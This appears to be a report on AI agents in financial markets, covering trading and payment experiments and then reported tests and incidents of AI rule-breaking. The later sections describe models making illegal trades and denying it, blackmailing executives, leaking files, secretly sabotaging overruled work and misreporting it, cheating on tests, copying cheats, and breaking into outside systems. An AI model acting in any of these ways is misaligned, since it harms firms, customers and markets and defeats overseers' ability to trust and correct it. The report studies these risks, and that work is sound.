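If AI traders copy each other, a few early sales could set off mass selling. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee tested whether language models copy each other. The two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran on 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

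The game has one asset, and its price starts at 50. News may have changed its true value to either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, which is right 70 per cent of the time. In each round one trader buys, sells or does nothing, and a computerised market maker then adjusts the price. Everyone can see the earlier trades. Traders must state what they would do on each signal, so the researchers can tell whether the signal affects their decision. A trader is following the crowd if they would buy on both signals after most others have bought.

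In one version, everybody knows there has been news. The price then reflects all the earlier trades, so traders should always follow their own signals. In the other, the market maker puts the chance of news at only 15 per cent and moves the price slowly. Traders who receive a signal know there has been news, so they can profit by following the crowd.

Hansen and Lee used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. In each version, each model played four sessions of eight rounds with eight agents, making about 256 decisions. The table shows averages across the four models.

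| | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone knows there is news** | | |
| Followed their own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Followed the crowd | 5% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd | 9% | 9% |
| **The market maker doubts there is news** | | |
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Followed the crowd | 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd | 2% | 0% |

In most of the remaining decisions, the trader would have done nothing on at least one of the signals. This is good evidence that language models do not copy other traders by default. But the professionals rarely followed the crowd either, so the AI agents had little room to improve on them. (The professionals' figures for following or opposing the crowd are estimates, because the original study did not report them in that form.)

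The agents avoided herding mainly because they ignored earlier trades. In one session, after four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade, the price was 61.77. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, without accounting for the earlier trades, so it planned to buy on white and sell on blue. For a trader who knows there has been news, each extra purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26. For the market maker, who is unsure whether there has been news, the figure is only 1.17. With three more purchases than sales, the informed trader's odds are about 11.5 to 1. A blue signal cuts them to about 5 to 1, which still makes the asset worth about 83, so the right decision was to buy on either signal.

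Hansen and Lee then told the agents when following the crowd would be profitable. In the second version, the agents followed the crowd in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency. A trading firm would presumably want that extra profit, but outside a laboratory nobody can tell an AI exactly when the crowd is right.

In longer simulations of 100 rounds, prices usually reached the true value faster with the guided agents than with the other traders, so a supervisor watching such a market on a typical day would see an improvement. By the end, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in three-quarters of the 1,000 simulations. But in the worst one it was wrong by 99.99, almost the largest error possible, because a few early traders had received false signals and the others had followed them.

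Unfamiliar information caused a different kind of failure. In the second version, the agents followed their signals 98.5 per cent of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the colours. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards and Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd, but the more advanced Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. Hansen and Lee suggest that this could matter if a shock gives familiar information a new meaning. For example, an interest-rate cut is usually good news for shares, but an emergency cut may be a sign that a bank is in trouble.

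The private signals are the main reason to doubt that the result applies to real markets. Liu points out in a conference response to the paper, also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, that almost all the information available to AI is public. Eight traders who each have their own signal will all be wrong about once in 15,000 times, but eight who share one signal will all be wrong 30 per cent of the time, even if none of them copies another. Liu also asks whether the models had simply learned from the finance professionals who help train them that investors should not herd.

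Hansen and Lee used the same random draws for every model, so the main comparison is based on four sets of draws for each version of the game. The effective sample is therefore smaller than the number of decisions.

### Traders that learn not to compete

Unlike a language model, which starts with habits from its training text, a reinforcement-learning trader can start with none and learn by trial and error what makes money, like Flo in Hall's thought experiment. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market with traders of this kind. The traders learned to hold back from competing with each other and made larger profits than they would have in a competitive market.

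Suppose several traders know that a share is worth more than its price. Each purchase raises the price and reveals some of what they know. If they compete, each has a reason to buy a little more than the others, and the price soon gets close to the true value. They all earn more if they buy cautiously, because the price then stays low for longer. Human traders would normally need an agreement to keep buying cautiously, because each could gain by buying more. The AI traders did so "without agreement, communication, or intent."

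The traders used Q-learning, as Yang (2025) explains in a conference response to the paper. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another.

Dou and colleagues found that AI traders can reach collusive profits in two ways. In the first, a price trigger, the traders learn to treat an unusual price as a sign that someone has traded too much, and respond by trading aggressively themselves, which cuts everyone's profits. A trader that trades too much therefore gains briefly, then loses more than it gained. This works only if the price reveals the excess trading, so there must be little random trading to hide it. It also requires many investors who pay no attention to new information, because otherwise the price adjusts too efficiently.

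The other is a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose an aggressive order is equally likely to gain $40 or lose $20, for an average profit of $10, while a cautious order always earns $8. A trader that loses money on its first few aggressive orders will underestimate their average profit and almost stop placing them, so it has little chance to correct the estimate. A trader that gets lucky with its first aggressive orders will keep placing them until its estimate is about right. Only the pessimistic mistake lasts, and traders with the same learning method tend to make it together. The researchers called this "artificial stupidity", according to a Knowledge at Wharton article on an earlier version of the research.

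Either way, the traders' orders reveal less of what they know, so prices contain less information. Dou and colleagues also found that liquidity can fall. The experiment does not show a market panic, since the traders hold back rather than rush to trade. It is relevant mostly to step 1 of the rogue AI argument, because the programs learned behaviour that their owners might not have intended and that a regulator might want to stop. It also casts some doubt on the defence that well-informed traders will quickly correct a wrong price, because they might learn to correct it slowly.

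Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and the researchers say there was none. This is a fair reason not to blame anyone, but the other investors in the simulation get the same bad prices whatever the behaviour is called.

The more serious weakness is that the traders learned in an artificial market until their behaviour settled. In a real market, competitors change their methods and new firms arrive, so the traders' behaviour may never settle. A firm might also switch off a trader that lost money while learning, although the firm could do the early training in a simulation.

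### Obedience at a loss

Language models seem to prioritize their instructions over profit. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o trade a single stock through an order book. Each agent had written instructions to act as, for example, a value investor, a market maker or an optimist. The agents kept to these roles even when it cost them money.

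The share paid an expected dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earned 5 per cent interest, so the share was worth $1.40 ÷ 0.05 = $28. In two of the experiments, eight agents traded for 15 rounds with no fixed end date. The price rose towards $28 when it started at $14, but stayed far above $28 when it started at $56.

The mix of traders could explain this apparent tendency to sustain bubbles. The eight agents included two optimists and no pessimists. Short selling might have brought the price down, but the rules banned it. In another experiment, which Hansen and Lee cite, language models with full information about dividends and interest rates priced an asset close to its true value. Lopez-Lira presents only one price path for each starting price and does not report the number of repeat runs, so the difference could be partly due to chance. The paper also describes a 100-round stress test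 but does not discuss its results.

All the agents ran on the same model but traded differently because their instructions differed. This supports the earlier objection that firms with different mandates could use the same model without acting alike. Lopez-Lira warns that similar models with similar prompts might still respond in the same way and destabilise a market, but the experiment did not measure how often this happens.

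The agents' obedience is reassuring if their instructions are good, but they also kept following bad instructions that lost them money. A human trader would probably stop and ask questions after repeated losses. Changing the reward also had little effect on the agents in Hansen and Lee's experiment. They made nearly the same decisions when told that each lira was worth nothing as when told it was worth £1 million. A firm therefore shouldn't expect a language model to abandon a harmful strategy just because it loses money.

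### Four hundred agents and one headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents based on language models. They rated how well each design could foresee a crash, react to it, limit the losses and recover afterwards. Twelve of the 15 received no credit in at least one of these areas. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond, and none described both tracing where news came from and checking it against other sources.

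Researchers had published code for seven of the designs, and none of the seven enforced a limit, outside the model itself, on losses or positions. Four of them lacked a part described in their own documentation, and in one case the missing part was the agent responsible for managing risk.

These are research projects, though, and none of the seven code releases could send orders to a market. A firm that added this ability could add limits at the same point, and its broker would impose limits too. The ratings also involve a lot of judgement. Wang and Saxena compared them with an AI system's ratings of the same designs, and the two sets differed on 53 per cent of the individual ratings.

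To estimate the damage that could result from the missing controls, Wang and Saxena tested three recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. All three sold their whole position in a stock after a single fake headline, and did the same after reading the false press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that made the same decisions. The fake headline crashed the market in every run because the agents all sold everything at almost the same time. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline.

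The agents could worsen a crash even without a false report. When 400 of them used a model that sold as prices dropped, a simulated fall the size of the 2010 flash crash deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. Automatic halts and firm loss limits, both outside the model, removed this effect and the effect of the headline.

Selling on apparently terrible news can be reasonable, and human investors did it in 2000. The agents did so much damage because each sold its whole position in one order. Citigroup's software avoided this in 2022 by spreading its sales over the day. The number of agents also doesn't determine their effect on its own. Four hundred agents could overwhelm trading in a small company's shares but have no visible effect on a large company's shares, unless they controlled a great deal of money.

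### A cautious bank and its neighbours

AI could also spread trouble through payments. Banks pay each other throughout the day from limited funds at the central bank, and each relies partly on incoming payments to make its own. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), tested whether OpenAI's o3 could manage these payments for one bank. They gave it three short problems and ran each ten times.

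| Problem | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments to make, and an urgent $10 payment may follow | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 to make. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Pay only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must choose how much cash to set aside at a cost, given likely payments in and out | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

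The answers were sensible but not always the best. In the second problem, the bank could have paid the $2 instead of the $1 without any extra risk. If the expected $2 arrived, it would still have had the $10 it might need, and if the money didn't arrive, it would have been short whichever payment it had made.

Aldasoro and Desai also had a newer version of ChatGPT complete a questionnaire about similar problems without help. Some questions described suspicious payments, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent between $1 million and $5 million. In these cases, ChatGPT tended to request human intervention, which is the right response to possible fraud or error.

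The experiment's results are encouraging for routine work at a single bank, but the model's consistency could be dangerous if many banks used it. Suppose two banks each have $10, each owes the other two $1 payments, and each fears it will have to make an urgent $10 payment. If both pay what they owe, each sends $2, receives $2 and still has $10. If both follow the model's answer to the first problem, none of the $1 payments goes through. In a large network, such delays can spread from bank to bank until payments stop.

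The model also delayed both small payments in all ten runs when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5 per cent, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1 per cent. This caution may be right for a bank that pays nothing for delays, and the problem did not state a cost. But a rumour could easily persuade every bank that the risk was above 0.5 per cent. Aldasoro and Desai tested one agent at a time, so their results do not show whether many agents would learn to coordinate or would bring payments to a halt. They recommend simulating many agents together.

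### Why the results differ

The agents that avoided the crowd and the agents that crashed the market had different kinds of information.

| Experiment | Agents' information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | A separate signal for each agent | No agent followed the crowd |
| Hansen and Lee, with guidance | Separate signals and advice on when to follow others | Agents followed the crowd in 47% of decisions in the second version |
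| Ross and colleagues | The same commentary for all agents | False commentary moved the price away from the true value |
| Wang and Saxena | The same headline for all agents | All agents sold everything |

These results are compatible because language models may be less likely than people to copy other traders but may still sell together when they read the same news. In one measurement that Wang and Saxena cite, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Under Ross and colleagues' formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between their forecasts. The measurement also suggests that Kohli's figure of about two independent investors, which depended on an assumption, was not far too pessimistic.

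The choice of model matters too. When everyone knew there was news, Llama 3 followed its own signal in 98 per cent of decisions and Claude 3.5 in only 37 per cent. An average of four models can therefore be a poor guide to any one of them, so a bank would need to test the model it planned to use.

Dou and colleagues' traders behaved so differently from Lopez-Lira's because their incentives were different. Dou's traders learned only from profit and changed their behaviour to earn more, while Lopez-Lira's followed a description of a role. If a firm trained a language model further on trading profits, the model might do some of both, but none of these experiments tested this.

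Differences in market design probably explain the studies' largest disagreement about crashes. Wang and Saxena found that simulated markets crash once enough agents take part, whereas Kohli found no tipping point. Kohli's agents managed a modest part of a market of large stocks, while Wang and Saxena's all sold one stock at once. Real AI trading will probably fall between these cases, closer to Kohli's in an index of large companies and closer to Wang and Saxena's in a small stock popular with users of the same app.

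### What small markets leave out

The lack of real money may matter less than it seems, at least for language models, since promising them £1 million per lira made so little difference. The missing institutions are a bigger problem. Hansen and Lee's market maker always trades at the displayed price, so buyers can never disappear as they did in May 2010. Lopez-Lira's agents cannot borrow, so they never get a margin call. Aldasoro and Desai's bank has no other institutions around it that can fail. Like Kohli's simulation, these experiments therefore cannot show a disruption becoming a financial crisis.

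The experiments also provide little evidence of how people would react to AI traders. Hansen and Lee simulated a market in which half the traders behaved like the professionals and half like the AI agents, and prices approached the true value quickly. But they assumed that neither group would change its behavior in a mixed market. People might sell sooner if they thought machines were about to sell, or might learn to profit from the machines' mistakes.

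Most of the language models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently, as Claude 3.7 did when the colours changed. A model's training data may also include descriptions of a well-known experiment, such as the one from 2009, and the answer economists consider right.

None of the agents in these experiments was rogue. They pursued profit or did the job they were given, and the researchers could stop them at any time. Tests of whether models break rules, such as the one in which GPT-4 traded on an inside tip, usually don't include a working market that the misconduct could disrupt.

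In June 2026 the BIS launched a larger experiment, Project Logos, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The researchers will observe how the models interpret information, divide their money and respond to constraints. BIS also plans to study what makes the models' decisions similar, whether the models amplify stress and whether interventions change their behaviour.

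BIS listed the project as ongoing in June and gave no results. It could help settle how much shared models matter for ordinary investment decisions, the point on which Kohli and the other researchers differ most. Because it studies how managers divide up a portfolio, it is less likely to show what AI traders would do in a five-minute crash.

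## Tests and incidents in which AI systems broke rules

Step 1 of the rogue AI argument requires a system that acts against its operators' wishes. The agents in the simulated markets had few rules to break, so they provided little evidence about whether AI systems would do this. Other researchers have put models in situations where breaking a rule would help them do a job, and in 2026 several models got into real computer systems without permission during tests.

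### The insider-trading experiment

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a share portfolio for a fictional firm. The model could look up market data, get recommendations from an analysis tool, message colleagues and trade, and it had to give its manager a reason for each trade. One simulated colleague wrote that the firm was struggling and needed to make money. Another passed on advance news of a merger. Employees also told the model that using such information was illegal, and it acknowledged that it should not use it, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*.

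The researchers collected 300 responses. GPT-4 bought the shares in about 75 per cent of them, according to The Batch's *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*. In about 78 per cent of those cases, it left the tip out of its explanation. When the researchers then asked whether it had known about the merger, it said no about 88 per cent of the time. Roughly half of all runs therefore ended with an illegal trade, a misleading report and a false denial.

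The researchers also varied the pressure and the instructions. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Version of the test | Made the illegal trade | Hid the reason for it | Hidden illegal trades, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pressure | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| Instructions discouraged illegal trades | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| No e-mail about the firm's poor results | 10% | 61% | 6% |
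| No pressure | 0% | – | 0% |

Discouraging GPT-4 from making illegal trades cut its hidden illegal trades by almost 90%, though it became more likely to hide any illegal trades it still made.

One objection is that the researchers contrived the situation. They wrote the reasoning that came before the model's simulated actions, including a remark that trading on inside information "could also risk the firm if we are caught." GPT-4 was therefore continuing reasoning that already treated the law as a matter of getting caught. Hobbhahn told the BBC that his team had to look for such scenarios, and that the behaviour was "more of an accident" than a plot.

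The objection is right that a test researchers built to produce a failure can't show how often the failure happens elsewhere. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the result, because bad quarters and careless tips are common at trading firms. If 1,000 agents each met such a situation once a year and behaved as GPT-4 did when discouraged, they would make about 80 illegal trades and report about four of them honestly.

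GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4's purchases, like the trades on stolen press releases, would have been unlikely to cause a panic.

### Agents with access to confidential files

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. The models could read company e-mails and act on their own. Some blackmailed executives, at rates of up to 96 per cent, and some leaked defence blueprints, VentureBeat reported. They did this when they faced a shutdown or could not reach their goals in an acceptable way. Anthropic had deliberately limited the models' choices, according to Fortune (2025), so the 96 per cent rate does not show how often an office assistant would try blackmail, but the similar behaviour of models from competing companies is harder to dismiss.

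Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which also describes new failures in more recent models. One of its scenarios resembles the insider-trading experiment. A fictional founder who is closing his company has paid himself $35,000 of its money. He gets an AI agent on his laptop to tell investors that $180,000 is left to share out, then asks it to tidy up the records that mention the payment.

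Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures, partly because they had refined the scenario mostly by testing it on two models. The sample is also small, so a result of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent.

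An agent that tampers with records for Marcus is obeying a dishonest person, so this is misuse. But in another run, GPT-5.5 acted against him after finding stronger evidence of fraud. It sent facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure and, after he told it to stop, warned investors not to rely on the figure.

This failure may matter more for financial markets. Suppose an agent at a bank found an undisclosed loss and decided that depositors deserved to know. Even if the agent meant well and its claims were true, a few e-mails could start a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank. The agent might also have misread the accounts. Lynch and colleagues argue that a model in this position should refuse further help, because a leak is irreversible and the model may be wrong about its user.

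At least one real AI agent has already published something damaging on its own initiative. After a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected the agent's code, the agent posted a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

Lynch and colleagues also tested whether models would secretly sabotage work they objected to. In a fictional research project, the project lead had overruled the agent's objections to an experiment and told it the decision was final. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well, then admitted this when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though most sometimes blocked or changed the work openly. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test,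 so its behaviour in a real company could differ.

Gemini acted like a bank's risk system that rates an order to cut a position as a mistake, leaves the position unchanged and reports that it has carried out the order. The managers would misjudge the bank's exposure until someone checked.

A firm might use a second AI model to check the first, but the checker's answers can depend on how they will be used. Lynch and colleagues had Claude models label records in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When the prompt said that an honest label would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. This fell to 16.7 per cent when the prompt said that an honest label would have the opposite effect. Stricter definitions reduced the original figure to 6.7 per cent, largely because the model declined to answer instead.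 The researchers chose subjects on which Claude models tend to show preferences, so the results might not apply to a model checking trades for a bank.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. It averages the results of 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

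The table combines Gray Swan's figures with some from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker. The last column shows the chance that an agent would cheat at least once in ten such tasks, assuming the tasks are independent.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least once in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
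| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | More than 99% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | More than 99% |

The rate of cheating therefore depends heavily on the choice of model. Even at the lowest rate, a bank whose agents performed 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about 80 cases of cheating. Gray Swan's scenarios probably offer more temptation than typical office work, though, and most of the cheating would do no harm outside the firm.

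The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs cybersecurity tests in which models look for a hidden piece of data within set limits. Every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

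Asking a model whether it has cheated is not a reliable check. UK AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. This resembles GPT-4's denials in 2023, but AISI suggests that some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed, in which case their answers would still mislead a manager who relied on them.

Clear instructions greatly reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Listing the forbidden behaviour and threatening automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and attempts shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own computers. An instruction against cheating led four models to cheat more.

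It is uncertain how well cheating on small tasks predicts a model's conduct when a lot of money is at stake. Cawley (2026) reports the view stated in the title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some research supports this view. InternetUA's report mentions Anthropic experiments from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a model might cut corners on a storage task because it judges the shortcut harmless, and still refuse to forge a bank's accounts.

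### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent's cheating can also encourage others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see what their teammates had submitted. In the first round, before any work had been submitted, 33 per cent cheated when they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated.

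Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating, as 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents started a new problem with no earlier work to look at, 70 per cent of those that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not.

These agents copied each other far more than the AI traders in Hansen and Lee's game, which ignored earlier trades. This may be because another agent can use a successful cheat immediately, while someone else's purchase is only weak evidence of a share's value. If so, agents at different firms might copy each other's tricks for getting round limits even if they don't copy each other's trades.

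Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, in which 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. These results give a rough estimate of the branching ratio in Nagaraj and Lee's theory. If three other agents could see each cheat, the ratio would be about 1.3, high enough for an outbreak to reach a large part of the group. The true ratio would be lower if many of the agents that cheated had more than one cheating neighbour. Competing banks do not normally let their agents read each other's work, so cheating is most likely to spread this way inside one firm or on a platform that many firms share.

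### Break-ins during tests

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to their test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had said the models had no malicious intent.

OpenAI attributes the incident partly to the models' persistence with tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one they had solved. A firm that requires a trading agent to earn 20 per cent a year in a flat market puts the agent in a similar position and gives it a reason to look for forbidden ways to reach the target.

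Most of the agents already had the correct answer but carried on because they misunderstood how the test would score them. The break-in didn't improve their results, so a bank can't assume that an agent will leave a system alone just because it has nothing to gain there.

Some agents noted in their reasoning that the outside company was probably off limits. One paused for this reason, but another told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them, which makes Nagaraj and Lee's idea of a fault that spreads by persuasion more plausible.

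The agents got into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 12 July, but OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own models until 20 July. Fortune reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but their safety rules blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Delays like these would be much more serious in a market, where the worst of a disruption can be over in half an hour.

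Claude models have also gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Three of the cases came from a search of about 141,000 test records. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

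These cases are weaker evidence of defiance, because the models had been given false information about the environment they were running in. Financial firms could easily make the same mistake, because they routinely test trading software on past prices. If someone connected an agent's account to a live exchange, the agent might still treat its trades as a test and take reckless risks.

In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). As in the other incidents, the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the rate for an ordinary customer's agent should be much lower.

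### Forbidden methods and harmful aims

In most of these cases, the model was pursuing a goal people had given it, and only its methods broke the rules. GPT-4 was supposed to make money for its firm, and the models that broke into other companies' systems were supposed to pass a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task."

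Two cases come closer to a rogue AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked against its operators' decision and hid what it was doing, though only in a fictional company. On real systems, some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group, which is the sort of unplanned subgoal that Bengio predicted.

None of these models set out to harm a market, and there is no sign that any had a lasting aim to cause harm. There is therefore good evidence for step 1 if it only requires an AI to break rules to finish a job, but very little if the AI must want to cause a panic. Rule-breaking of this kind is enough for some versions of the scenario. For example, an agent under pressure to make a losing short sale profitable might publish a false report about the company, without caring how this affected anyone else.

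Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims or values that conflict with what the developer intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

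The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had rated a similar risk as "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

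Limited ability is less reassuring about markets, because an agent needs little skill at deception to send a bad order or e-mail a bank's depositors. It will also become less reassuring as models improve. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that abilities and behaviour could change suddenly in larger models.

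## How AI is used in finance now and what authorities conclude

An AI agent can send a bad order only if someone has connected it to a trading account. The Bank of England and FCA survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026) covers how firms use AI and how much they let it do. Most of the firms that answered the questions about AI agents were using them, but almost none let them act freely.

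### What firms let AI agents do

The regulators received answers from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. About 86 per cent of them used AI, compared with 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned that the surveys are hard to compare because their scope and respondents differed.

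Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which included the questions about agents. The last column shows the approximate number of firms that gave each answer, and a firm can be counted in several rows.

| What the firm uses AI agents for | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Acting within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Acting alone, except where a person must approve | 22% | 23 |
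| Acting with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |
| Sending automated messages to customers | 16% | 17 |
| Trading, paying or approving outcomes for customers, including plans for the next year | At most 9% | At most 9 |

Two firms are very few to generalise from. If the 105 firms were a random sample, the true share with broadly autonomous agents could be as high as 7 per cent. Counting firms also leaves out their size, and one large fund with an autonomous agent could matter more than dozens of small brokers without one.

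The survey is better evidence of how many firms let a language model decide what to do next than of how many trades people approve. Older trading algorithms have sent orders without human approval for decades, as the flash crash showed, and a firm would probably not count them as AI agents.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest firms, don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. This is more reassuring than the percentages, because a lone AI would need billions of dollars to move a market by trading, and only firms of roughly this size could give it that much. Traders at these firms can still follow an AI's advice, though, so a bad recommendation could reach the market.

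A June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, seems to contradict the UK survey. The report found that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those firms had given them autonomy, according to the news site CIO Dive. That is 58 per cent of all firms, compared with 2 per cent in the UK. The two surveys probably define autonomy differently. If autonomy includes acting within preset rules, the UK figure is between 46 and 70 per cent, depending on how many firms gave more than one answer.

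The regulators' previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also produced a figure of 2 per cent, but this was the share of AI uses that involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack. The 2026 figure is the share of firms with at least one broadly autonomous agent. The 2024 figure also covered every kind of AI, including simple models that might approve a small loan. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether autonomy has grown. Most of the models in 2024 had low "materiality", meaning that a failure would have had little effect, for example because the model dealt with few customers.

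### Which uses combine live data with the power to act

Trading and payment agents are among the rarest kinds of agent. The UK firms mostly used agents for office work and writing software, and these agents can do damage too.

| Type of agent | What it might see | What it might be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | E-mails, client files, unpublished results | Send or forward messages |
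| Coding agent | Source code, sometimes passwords | Change software that trades or pays |
| Customer service agent | Balances and complaints | Give many customers false information |
| Trading or payment agent | Prices, orders, cash positions | Trade or pay |
| A customer's own agent | One customer's accounts, interest rates elsewhere | Move savings or sell investments |

Firms have therefore mostly kept AI agents away from trading while giving them some of the access they would need to leak a document or mislead customers. If firms carry out their plans, the share with agents that write to customers will rise from 16 to 34 per cent within a year. An AI office assistant with an e-mail account and access to a bank's unpublished results has nearly everything it needs to leak them.

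A coding agent could cause a trading accident even at a firm that bans AI from making trading decisions, unless someone checked its work properly. Knight Capital had such an accident after a faulty software installation by a technician who never placed a trade.

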